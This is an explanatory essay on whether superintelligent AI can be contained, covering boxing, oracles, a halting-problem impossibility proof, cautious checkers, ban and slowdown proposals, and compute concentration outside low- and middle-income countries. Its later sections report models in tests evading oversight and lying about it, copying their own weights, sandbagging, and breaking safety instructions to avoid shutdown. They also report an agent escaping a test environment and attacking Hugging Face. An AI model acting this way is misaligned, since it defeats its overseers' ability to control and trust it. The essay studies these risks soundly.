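# The debate on containing superintelligence, and its relevance to low- and middle-income countries

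## What are people arguing about, and who builds the systems in question?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether people could keep such a system under control, and about what to do if they could not. The debate is mainly among people in the United States, China and a few rich countries. Most people live in other countries, which will use very capable AI, or live with its effects, without having built it.

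The idea of superintelligence dates back at least to the 1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass people in all intellectual activities. According to Nautilus' *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name* (2026), Good thought such a machine could design even more intelligent machines, a runaway process he called an intelligence explosion. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the word "superintelligence" with his 2014 book of that name. He defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans across virtually all domains", as quoted in Business Today's *What is ‘super intelligence’?*. In a 1998 paper, Bostrom had listed scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among these domains, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία*.

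Superintelligence differs from a very good tool in its breadth. A program that finds new drugs faster than any laboratory but can do nothing else does not qualify. Social skills are on the list because a machine more persuasive than people could manipulate the people guarding it. None of these definitions comes with a test, and researchers have not agreed on a score at which a system becomes superintelligent or reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. Some disputes about how near either one is are therefore partly about what the terms mean.

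### Limiting a system and shaping its aims

Containment means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect, so that it can do no serious harm whatever its aims. A shop owner might restrict a bookkeeper in a similar way, by letting them read the accounts but not move money, and by insisting on signing every payment. If these measures work at all, they work on a dishonest bookkeeper as well as an honest one, because they limit what the bookkeeper can do.

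The owner could instead look for a bookkeeper who wants the shop to do well, and spend time teaching that person how the shop works. An owner who was sure of the bookkeeper could hand over the keys to the safe. This approach corresponds to alignment, which means making a system's aims match what people intend. "Aims" here means the outcomes that the system's behaviour tends towards, and need not imply any inner life.

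Most owners do some of both. A bookkeeper needs permissions to do the job, but each one increases what could go wrong. The controls also assume that the owner can follow the books. If the bookkeeper understands finance far better than the owner and argues better too, the owner ends up signing whatever the bookkeeper explains. The containment problem is whether people can contain a system much more capable than they are while keeping it useful.

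Both methods are supposed to prevent loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. This does not require superintelligence. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the work of 40 experts from every region, ties the risk to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal using whatever tools they have. The panel found that developers lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that some systems had broken their safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid a shutdown. Such tests show that the behaviour can occur, but they are a poor guide to how often it would occur elsewhere. In a statement released with the report, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI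 will not cause catastrophic harm (United Nations, 2026). This claim does not indicate how likely such harm is.

Model risk is danger that comes from what a model is able to do, such as deceiving a tester or resisting a shutdown. Deployment risk comes from how people use a system in a particular place, with its institutions and languages. The United Nations panel notes that current models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and that safeguards may miss a scam run in an East African language over mobile money. A model that passes every test in California could therefore still cause harm in Kampala. The two risks overlap, since a model's ability to deceive matters more where nobody is equipped to detect it.

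One proposed remedy is pacing, which means slowing or spacing out advances in the most capable AI without stopping them. Another is the AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. A third is capacity-building, which means giving a country the skills, data, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI for itself.

### The White House and "super intelligence"

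Since September 2026, official US documents have used "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, which is different from the superintelligence in this debate. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that US documents would replace "artificial" with "super". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports his reason, which was that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". Arthur Samuel, one of the field's pioneers, also feared that the name made the research seem phony, according to Nautilus.

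On the day of the speech, an official in the State Department bureau that runs US missions to UN agencies emailed staff to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in all documents and positions (Lee 2026, *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’*, Associated Press). A week later Trump signed an executive order under which federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). Laws and previously issued regulations and contracts keep the old term.

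The order uses "Super Intelligence" to mean whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) summarises that definition as a machine-based system that can, for objectives that people set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. Read literally, this definition includes spam filters. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition closer to the new name, but the existing definition applies until the president or Congress replaces it.

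Outside the federal government, usage has split. Trump wrote on 27 October that he would ban the old term in "everything else" as well, but IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026) notes that the order binds only the executive branch. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX used the new term on their autumn earnings calls, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept saying "AI", according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. The White House announced that the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to the new term. China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects" the American wording, according to AFP's *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*, and Xi's interpreters kept using the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence.

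The different meanings of "superintelligence" can be hard to follow even within one news story. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* begins with an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with "SI", meaning military AI in general. Further down, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, doubts that humanity could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, which is Bostrom's sense of the word. Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence. If he means the word as his own order uses it, he is resisting rules on AI, a far more ordinary position than refusing to restrain a machine that could outwit everyone, which is what Bostrom's sense would imply. Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, calls for a ban on "artificial superintelligence", which a reader used to the White House's vocabulary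 might take to include chatbots.

Spelling doesn't reliably show whether "super intelligence" means AI in general or machines beyond human ability. Agencies write two words and researchers usually write one, but reporters spell it both ways when quoting Trump. It is safer to assume that the phrase means AI in general in any US official statement after 22 September 2026, unless the speaker plainly describes machines beyond human ability. On this reading, the channel for "SI incidents" that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up that month covers AI incidents of any kind. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* gives the example of a government report on the risks of "super intelligence", which could concern today's chatbots, more autonomous agents or a hypothetical system smarter than anyone. Because the State Department's instruction went to the bureau that deals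 with the UN, delegates from countries with few AI specialists are among the most likely to encounter such a text and have to guess which meaning is intended.

### Who builds advanced AI

AI in late 2026 falls short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but it has advanced quickly. Agents finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved famous conjectures that had long been open. A study cited by the United Nations panel found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete was doubling every four to seven months.

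Very few organisations can build such systems, because a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) takes huge amounts of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. According to the panel, in 2025 the United States had 75% of the combined computing power of the 500 largest known public and private AI supercomputers, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models.

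These shares reflect where the machines are, which is not always where their owners or users are, and they omit any cluster that outsiders have not identified. The number of models a country produces is also not proportional to its compute. On a looser count of "notable" models, American institutions produced 59 in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, so the United States had five times China's compute but fewer than twice as many notable models. A country can evidently do a lot with a 15% share. It is less clear whether one can do much with a fraction of the remaining 10%, which is split among Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and all of Africa and Latin America.

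Other countries do hold parts of the supply chain. ASML in Europe makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in East Asia manufactures those chips. Each has at least 80% of the world market for its product, as does the American chip designer NVIDIA. None of these firms is in a poor country. The cost of entry also keeps rising. By the panel's figures, yearly capital spending by the largest American cloud companies is projected to rise from roughly $150 billion in 2023 to $770 billion in 2026.

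Private firms made 91% of the notable models of 2025, so companies make many of the decisions about safeguards and about when a model is safe enough to release. Some of them publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. This appeals to ministries and start-ups without much compute of their own, because sensitive data can stay in the country and the developer cannot withdraw access later. But open-weight models are also harder to contain. The developer cannot monitor how people use a downloaded copy or stop them from removing its safeguards, and any limits the company places around the model on its own servers do not apply to that copy.

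### Names for the countries that do not build it

Writers use several labels for the rest of the world, and these labels do not cover the same countries. "Low- and middle-income countries" is the most exact. The World Bank sorts 218 economies by gross national income per person, and its *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains the current list, which holds until the end of June 2027. High income begins above $14,375, according to Zawya's *Jordan reclassified as upper-middle-income economy by World Bank* (2026), and every economy at or below that figure counts as low- or middle-income.

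Average income per person conceals both inequality within a country and the country's size. India is a lower-middle-income country but also one of the world's largest economies (Business Today, *World Bank rankings*, 2026), so its government has options that Togo's, in the same income group, does not. Revised statistics can also change a country's income group. Jordan moved up a group this year largely because its statisticians found that the economy was nearly 10% bigger than they had thought. Income is also only a rough proxy for a country's standing in AI. The United Nations panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models, so many rich governments depend on others too.

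"Global South" is a political term with no official list of members. It usually refers to the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America that share a history of colonial rule or of poverty relative to Europe and North America. The grouping is not strictly geographical, since it includes India, which lies north of the equator, and excludes Australia, which lies south of it. The term is useful for describing how governments group themselves in negotiations, but it hides how little some of them have in common. It can cover both an oil exporter building data centres and a country short of electricity for its clinics.

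"Global Majority" began as a name for people of African, Asian, Latin American and Indigenous descent, who make up most of humanity, and some writers now apply it to countries. They prefer it because it does not define people by what they lack. It is the least precise of the labels for guiding AI policy. It can include communities inside rich countries, and the people it describes have far less than half of the world's compute or of the votes in standards committees.

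China does not fit neatly into any of these groups. It ranks second in AI by every count above but is still a middle-income country. The World Bank put its income per person for 2025 at $14,230, $145 short of the high-income line. *Why China Doesn’t Want to Join the Ranks*, a Wall Street Journal article published by Hindustan Times, predicts that China will cross that line when the bank issues its next list in July 2027. The International Monetary Fund calls China an emerging and developing economy, the UN calls it developing, and at the World Trade Organization, where members choose their own label, China has chosen "developing".

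Xi said in 2024 that China would "always be a member of the Global South". This position helps China avoid obligations to some climate funds and approach African or Latin American governments as a fellow developing country. It also has some basis in Chinese incomes. NDTV Profit's *China Is About To Get A 'High-Income' Economy Tag* (2026) puts median disposable income in 2025 at 51,115 yuan in cities and 20,711 yuan in the countryside. But Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Chinese AI policy, calls China's claim to belong to the developing world "increasingly strained" as its economic weight becomes harder to play down.

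The share of AI computing power held by low- and middle-income countries depends heavily on whether China is counted among them. They hold at least 15% of the computing power in the largest known clusters if China is included, but some part of the 10% they share with Europe, Japan and the Gulf if it is not. If the World Bank reclassifies China as a high-income country in July 2027, the group's share will fall sharply even if the distribution of chips stays the same.

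## Can a superintelligent system be contained?

Nobody has shown whether people could contain a superintelligent system and still get much use from it. The best-known impossibility proof is sound but rules out less than its title suggests. The evidence from current AI concerns systems much weaker than a superintelligent one.

### The sealed box and the oracle

In an essay on the intelligence explosion, Good (1966, usually dated 1965) called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is an odd safeguard, because the instructions for controlling the machine would come from the machine itself. One that was not docile might give bad advice that sounded as good as a docile machine's.

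Later writers looked for controls that would work without the machine's cooperation. The simplest is the box, a computer with no network connection, no machinery attached and few channels to the outside. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book treats boxing as one of several forms of "capability control", which *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) lists in a table. Operators might also run the system on inferior hardware or feed it inferior data, set tripwires that shut it down when it becomes too dangerous, or make it depend on a reward they control. Bostrom's other family of methods, "motivation selection", is meant to give the system acceptable goals in advance, so it belongs to alignment.

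Bostrom found weaknesses in all of these methods. A system that works for a reward has a reason to secure it some other way, because its operators might withhold it or fail to notice that the system has met its goal. A tripwire detects only the signs of danger that its designers anticipated. Inferior hardware reduces the danger by making the system less capable, which is also its drawback.

A contained system must also have some way to pass information out, or no one can benefit from it. *Thinking Inside the Box*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, examines a very limited version of this, an "oracle" AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. A health ministry could ask an oracle for a cheaper malaria vaccine, read the recipe and decide for itself whether to manufacture it. People would carry out all the physical steps. The paper concludes that an oracle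 might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

An oracle is still dangerous because people act on its answers. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If an oracle gives the two prime factors of an enormous number, anyone can multiply them to check the answer. A vaccine recipe is harder to check because some side effects appear only after years, and advice on running an economy is harder still. An oracle is therefore safest for questions whose answers people can easily verify, which are not always the questions they most want to ask.

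Keepers could restrict a system's output further by allowing it to answer only "yes" or "no". A system that may write 300 characters, using 26 letters and a space, can choose among 27³⁰⁰ possible texts, a number with more than 400 digits, and one of them might persuade a keeper to release it. Allowing only two answers makes manipulation much harder, but a single false "yes" could still do great damage if, for example, the question was whether a reactor design is safe.

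### Isolation and usefulness

In *The Singularity*, the Australian philosopher David Chalmers (2010) considered a "leakproof" system, sealed so that no information passes between it and the human world. He argued that complete sealing is impossible or at least pointless, because a system has to affect people in some way to be useful or even interesting to them. At a minimum, they have to observe it, and observing it lets information out.

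Chalmers focused mostly on restricting the information that reaches the AI. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's account of a talk he gave on the subject, he suggested going slowly and creating AI inside simulated worlds, with no external input and no "red pills" (a reference to the film *The Matrix*, where such a pill reveals that the world is a simulation). People would watch the simulated minds, but those minds must be unable to tell how people react, because they could otherwise learn from the reactions how to persuade someone to let them out.

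Developers of current AI break this rule during training, before any containment is in place. Today's general-purpose models begin by learning from human text, images and code, as the United Nations panel explains, so they start with a vast record of how people argue and what convinces them. Developers then often adjust a model according to how people rate its answers, which gives it more information about how people react. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes an experiment in which such feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

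Containment is therefore a matter of degree. A system that can write text is more useful than one that can only say yes or no, and letting it run code, send messages or spend money makes it more useful still. Each of these abilities also adds a way to do harm. Bostrom's fully isolated machine, which Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate with a cage that blocks all radio signals, would provide none of the benefits of superintelligence, so anyone who wants some of them has to decide how much isolation to give up.

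### A proof that no perfect checker exists

The system's keepers could avoid this trade-off if they could inspect each proposed action and block only the harmful ones, without ever making a mistake. They would then lose nothing useful. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that such perfect inspection is mathematically impossible. Their paper circulated as a preprint in 2016, and a journal published a version in 2021.

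They describe a superintelligent machine as one that runs a program R on an input D, where D is the state of the world, and acts according to the output. The machine is "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that R, run on D, will harm people, and otherwise lets it act. Leaving the machine switched off would prevent all harm but would not count as containment, because it would also block harmless actions.

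Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that answers TRUE if running the program R on input D will harm people and FALSE if not. It must always reach an answer, and the answer must always be right. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that somebody has already written, in a precise programming language, perfectly reliable strategies for stopping a superintelligence from harming anyone. They show that even then, Harm cannot exist.

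Their proof relies on a result that Alan Turing published in the 1930s. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Turing showed that no general procedure can tell which is which. If there were such a procedure, called Halt, a programmer could use it to write a program called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary then runs forever if Halt's answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". So when Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what Halt says it will do. Halt is wrong either way, so no such procedure exists.

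To get from halting to harm, take any program T and any input I. T does nothing except compute, with no connection to the outside world, so it is harmless whatever it calculates. Now write a two-line program called HaltHarm:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a routine that certainly harms people and finishes in a finite time.

The computer reaches the second line only if the first line finishes, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if T stops on I. Suppose someone had a perfect Harm procedure and used it to inspect HaltHarm. An answer of TRUE would mean that T stops on I, and FALSE would mean that it never does. Since T could be any program and I any input, Harm would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. So there is no perfect Harm procedure.

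Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Suppose, for example, that T tests the even numbers one after another and stops only if it finds an exception. HaltHarm then hurts people only if the conjecture is false. A perfect checker would have to settle the conjecture to decide whether to let this two-line program run, and it would have to settle every other mathematical question that someone could put in the first line.

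### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about a checker that is right about every possible program, whereas someone trying to contain a system needs one that is right only about the programs somebody proposes to run. An example that Alfonseca and colleagues use to show how hard such questions are also illustrates this difference. "Busy beavers" are tiny programs that write the most symbols of any program their size that eventually stops, and no general procedure can identify them. For machines with five working states, the record-holder in 2016 wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other machines remained that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining cases and proved that the record could not be beaten, using arguments that worked for those particular machines rather than a general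 method.

Engineers have taken advantage of this for decades through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has certain properties. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that it works for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, in uses such as train scheduling, but they consider it no use for superintelligence. They argue that a superintelligent machine would use a programming language that can express any computation, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They think the machine would need all of this to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change.

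This argument is weaker than the theorem itself. The same programming language can express both predictable and unpredictable programs, so a builder who cares about containment can choose to write a predictable one. However, developers train their most capable systems rather than writing them line by line, and the result is an enormous collection of numbers whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. It may be possible to build very capable AI in a form that allows proofs about its behaviour. Alfonseca and colleagues have not shown otherwise, but nobody has yet done it.

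The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with *n* bits of memory and no new input must either stop within 2ⁿ steps or repeat itself forever, so in principle an inspector could run it and wait to see which. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply to real systems, but finding an answer in a reasonable time is still a practical obstacle. With only 300 bits, far less than the memory of a pocket calculator, the wait could exceed 10⁹⁰ steps.

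Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what an arbitrary program computes, to argue that people may not even be able to tell when superintelligence has arrived. Fox (2024) disputes this step in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. He finds that the theorem does not in general settle whether a machine has a given trait, such as being intelligent, moral or contained, so deciding this is not necessarily impossible. One reason for caution is that Rice's theorem concerns the relation between a program's inputs and outputs, whereas harm also depends on what the machine is attached to. A program that is harmless on an isolated laptop could be lethal in a hospital's drug pump.

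### What a cautious checker costs

A checker that rejects every program it cannot prove safe doesn't have to solve the halting problem. If its reasoning is sound and its definition of harm is right, it will never approve a harmful program. But it will also reject some harmless ones.

Suppose a town's water plant runs small programs to release disinfectant. A sensor gives a contamination reading, *s*, between 0 and 10, and the engineers define harm as any single release of more than 5 units. Their checker reads a program's text without running it, works out the largest value each quantity could have on its own, and combines these values to get an upper limit on the dose. It approves the program only if that limit is 5 units or less.

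| Program | Largest dose it could really release | Limit the checker can establish | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 3 units | 3 | 3 | Approve |
| Release *s* ÷ 2 | 5 | 5 | Approve |
| Release *s* × (10 − *s*) ÷ 5 | 5 | 20 | Refuse |
| Release 2 × *s* | 20 | 20 | Refuse |
| Look for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and release 8 units on finding one | 8 if the conjecture is false, otherwise 0 | 8 | Refuse |

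The first three programs are all harmless, but the checker refuses one of them, so the town can't use it. The checker treats *s* and 10 − *s* as if they were independent. Each can be as high as 10, so it calculates a possible dose of 10 × 10 ÷ 5, or 20 units. But the two can't both be 10 at once, and the highest possible dose is 5 units, when the reading is 5.

The engineers could add the algebra to the checker, which would then approve the third program. It would still refuse other harmless programs that require further mathematics to check. If the engineers wanted to run arbitrary programs, each improvement would let the checker approve more harmless ones, but it would always fail to approve some, because no checker can always give a verdict, approve every harmless program and refuse every harmful one.

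A simpler remedy is to add a line of code that reduces any dose above 5 to 5. The checker can then approve all five programs, including the one about Goldbach's conjecture, without anybody having to prove or disprove the conjecture. A valve that physically could not release more than 5 units would also work. This is the most convincing form of containment, because engineers can limit what a program does without understanding it.

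The valve works because the engineers reduced harm to one number at one outlet. Even so, they made a mistake, because a program that released 5 units every second would pass the check and might poison the town. For a system that gives advice or writes software, nobody knows where to put an equivalent check. Requiring the system to prove that its output is safe would help, because checking a proof is mechanical and far easier than finding one. But a proof needs an exact statement of what is to be proved. "This program never opens the patient database" can be made exact, but nobody has managed to do the same for "This economic plan will not hurt people", and it may be impossible. Fox quotes Bertrand Russell's observation that people do not realise how vague everything is until they try to make it precise.

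How much useful work a cautious checker would block in the case of superintelligence is therefore an open question, and the theorem gives no estimate. It would probably block a lot, because people would want such a system mainly for work that they could not do or follow themselves, and that work would be the hardest for the checker to approve.

### How much certainty is enough

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) goes beyond limits on checking programs and argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any means. He considers limits on a system's capabilities temporary measures at best. He accepts that some programs, such as one that plays noughts and crosses, are entirely controllable, but he concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He also places the burden of proof on those who think AI can be controlled, since nobody has shown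 that the control problem is solvable even in principle.

The absence of such a proof is weak evidence by itself. Yampolskiy quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who points out that "impossible" can mean either that someone has a mathematical proof or that the speaker cannot see a way to do it. The claim that safe AI is mathematically impossible covers every possible design, so one working design would refute it. Alfonseca and colleagues do have a mathematical proof, but it applies to a universal checker, not to every design.

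Much of the remaining disagreement is about what standard of safety to demand. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people run billions of programs on connected machines without a formal guarantee of safety. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app will not set off a chain of events that launches a missile, but people still use their phones. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligence, because its ability to adapt would make its behaviour harder to predict. Yampolskiy goes further and argues that partial safety is not enough when human extinction is possible.

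The theorem is nearly decisive for someone who requires certainty, at least for systems too complicated to verify, but it leaves the question largely open for someone willing to accept a very small risk, as people do with dams and aircraft. Confidence in dams and aircraft comes from long experience with failures that people survived and studied. A first failure with a superintelligent system might leave no one able to learn from it. This makes it harder to establish that the risk is low, though it doesn't show that the risk is high.

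### What current systems show

The United Nations panel found in July 2026 that developers lack reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems. The finding covers existing methods, and the panel made no claim about what is possible in principle. The report's summary describes reliable control methods as "lacking", a word that UN News (2026) repeated, while a later chapter uses the milder "underdeveloped".

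Much of the panel's reasoning concerns how models are checked. Since no one has a perfect Harm procedure, developers test a model and assume that it will behave similarly after release. The panel warns that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that current oversight does not reliably catch a model that hides its abilities or only appears to accept its training. It adds that having a person review the end of a process, or even every step, does not automatically improve the outcome, and that nobody has yet turned "human oversight" into a measurable requirement.

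In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at a level that would make it possible. They defined loss of control narrowly, as a situation in which AI operates outside anyone's control and people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. They also reported that some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others believe that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

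The experiments that Bengio and colleagues review give reason for concern, but they should be interpreted with caution. In one, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In another, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and parameters to a new server. Some models have scored lower than usual on tests of ability after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. These were all laboratory situations, and some strongly encouraged the behaviour. Bengio and colleagues add that models that behave like this usually fail in basic ways or get caught.

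Part of this reassurance soon became outdated. According to the report, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, and their inability to work alone for long periods was one of the main obstacles to loss of control. For some software tasks, that limit has since risen to a day or more. The report's chart on self-replication, which shows models doing well at obtaining computing power and less consistently at other steps, covers Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, both old by late 2026. Even so, an escape that people could not reverse would still require many abilities working together for a long time in the real world.

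*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, while pursuing its assigned task. Containment has to work against a system that pursues an assigned task too aggressively as well as one with hostile aims.

The two expert reports are compatible, since a system can be too weak to permanently escape human control even though nobody has a reliable method for controlling a stronger one. They are not fully independent, because Yoshua Bengio chaired one and co-chaired the panel behind the other, and at least two other researchers, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, took part in both. Their agreement is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two groups with no members in common.

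Researchers now mostly work on partial measures instead of looking for a perfect box. Some use one AI system to monitor another, or read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Others prepare "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a model is very unlikely to defeat its controls. There are also attempts to build a successor to the oracle, in the form of AI that predicts without pursuing goals and could serve as a guard over less trustworthy agents. Bengio and colleagues describe research on controlling possibly misaligned systems as still nascent. None of these measures has been tested on a superintelligent system, and each may fail if the system is much more capable than the people or AI watching it.

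The people who deploy AI decide how tightly to contain it. Bengio and colleagues emphasize which systems an AI is connected to, which resources it can reach and which actions it is allowed to take. An agent that controls cloud computers has many more ways to cause a disaster than a customer-service chatbot does. Operators can restrict an AI's permissions without solving any mathematical problem. But these restrictions make an agent less useful, so competing companies have a commercial reason to loosen them.

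## If containment cannot be guaranteed, what should be done?

Hardly anyone in this debate claims to have a guaranteed method of containment, and people disagree about what to do without one. Some campaigners and researchers want to ban superintelligence. Many people building advanced AI want the option of slowing down, while their companies continue with safeguards they hope will be good enough. A few strategists expect rival states to hold one another back by threatening sabotage. Sceptics think the discussion starts from a mistaken or self-interested picture of AI.

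### Forbidding superintelligence until it is safe

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, among the early signatories. The institute says more than 71,000 people have signed.

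The second condition is separate from the first, so a superintelligence that scientists agreed was safe would stay illegal if the public didn't want it. Neither condition has a measure or a body to decide when it has been met. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% of people in the institute's own polling agreed with the call and 5% supported the status quo. The institute polled American adults, which leaves open whether public opinion in other countries counts.

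Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California make the most uncompromising case for a ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training rewards an AI for good performance and leaves it with whatever internal tendencies produced that performance, which may not be the ones its developers wanted. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having children but did not stop them from inventing contraception. In their view, a superintelligence with slightly wrong aims would have uses for the land, energy and materials that people need to live, and a reason to stop people from building a competitor, so developers would have no second chance to get its aims right.

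The most disputed step in the argument is the claim that if we can't choose a superintelligence's aims exactly, its aims would be fatal to us. But the case for a ban doesn't depend on Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, argues that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants for risks hundreds of times less likely. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

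Scher and his co-authors, who work at the same institute as Soares, describe a treaty led by the United States and China. If the United States halted alone, it might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring, and smaller projects would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so training another model like it would be illegal, although people could keep using existing models.

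Inspectors would enforce the limits by monitoring chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common training format. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. Someone cheating with so few chips could therefore exceed the lower threshold quite easily but would struggle to reach the upper one.

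That calculation assumes that training methods won't improve, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number of operations. The treaty would therefore also forbid research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines inspection. This may be the hardest part to enforce, because researchers don't need a data centre to come up with new ideas.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. Scher and colleagues have a good answer to the first point, since their treaty would also bind China and the coalition would pressure countries that stayed out. Their answer to the third is weaker,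 because they give only general reasons for thinking that developers will not solve alignment in time. They also accept that a halt, which might last decades, would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead and could give authoritarian governments new opportunities, and that the political will for it does not exist. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban in law.

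### Slowing the frontier down

Support for pacing AI development is strongest among the people who build the systems. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", reproduced in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that the results might then outpace people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

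Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By one count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, about one in ten employees signed at Anthropic, one in thirty at OpenAI, and one in fifty at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. So the letter is better evidence of alarm among senior researchers than of what a typical employee thinks.

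They turned to the government because a company that slows down alone may lose to its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory puzzle in which two people do better if both cooperate than if both betray, yet each does better by betraying, whatever the other does. An outside authority can change the incentives by holding everyone to the same rule and checking that they follow it.

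In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally badly aligned group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

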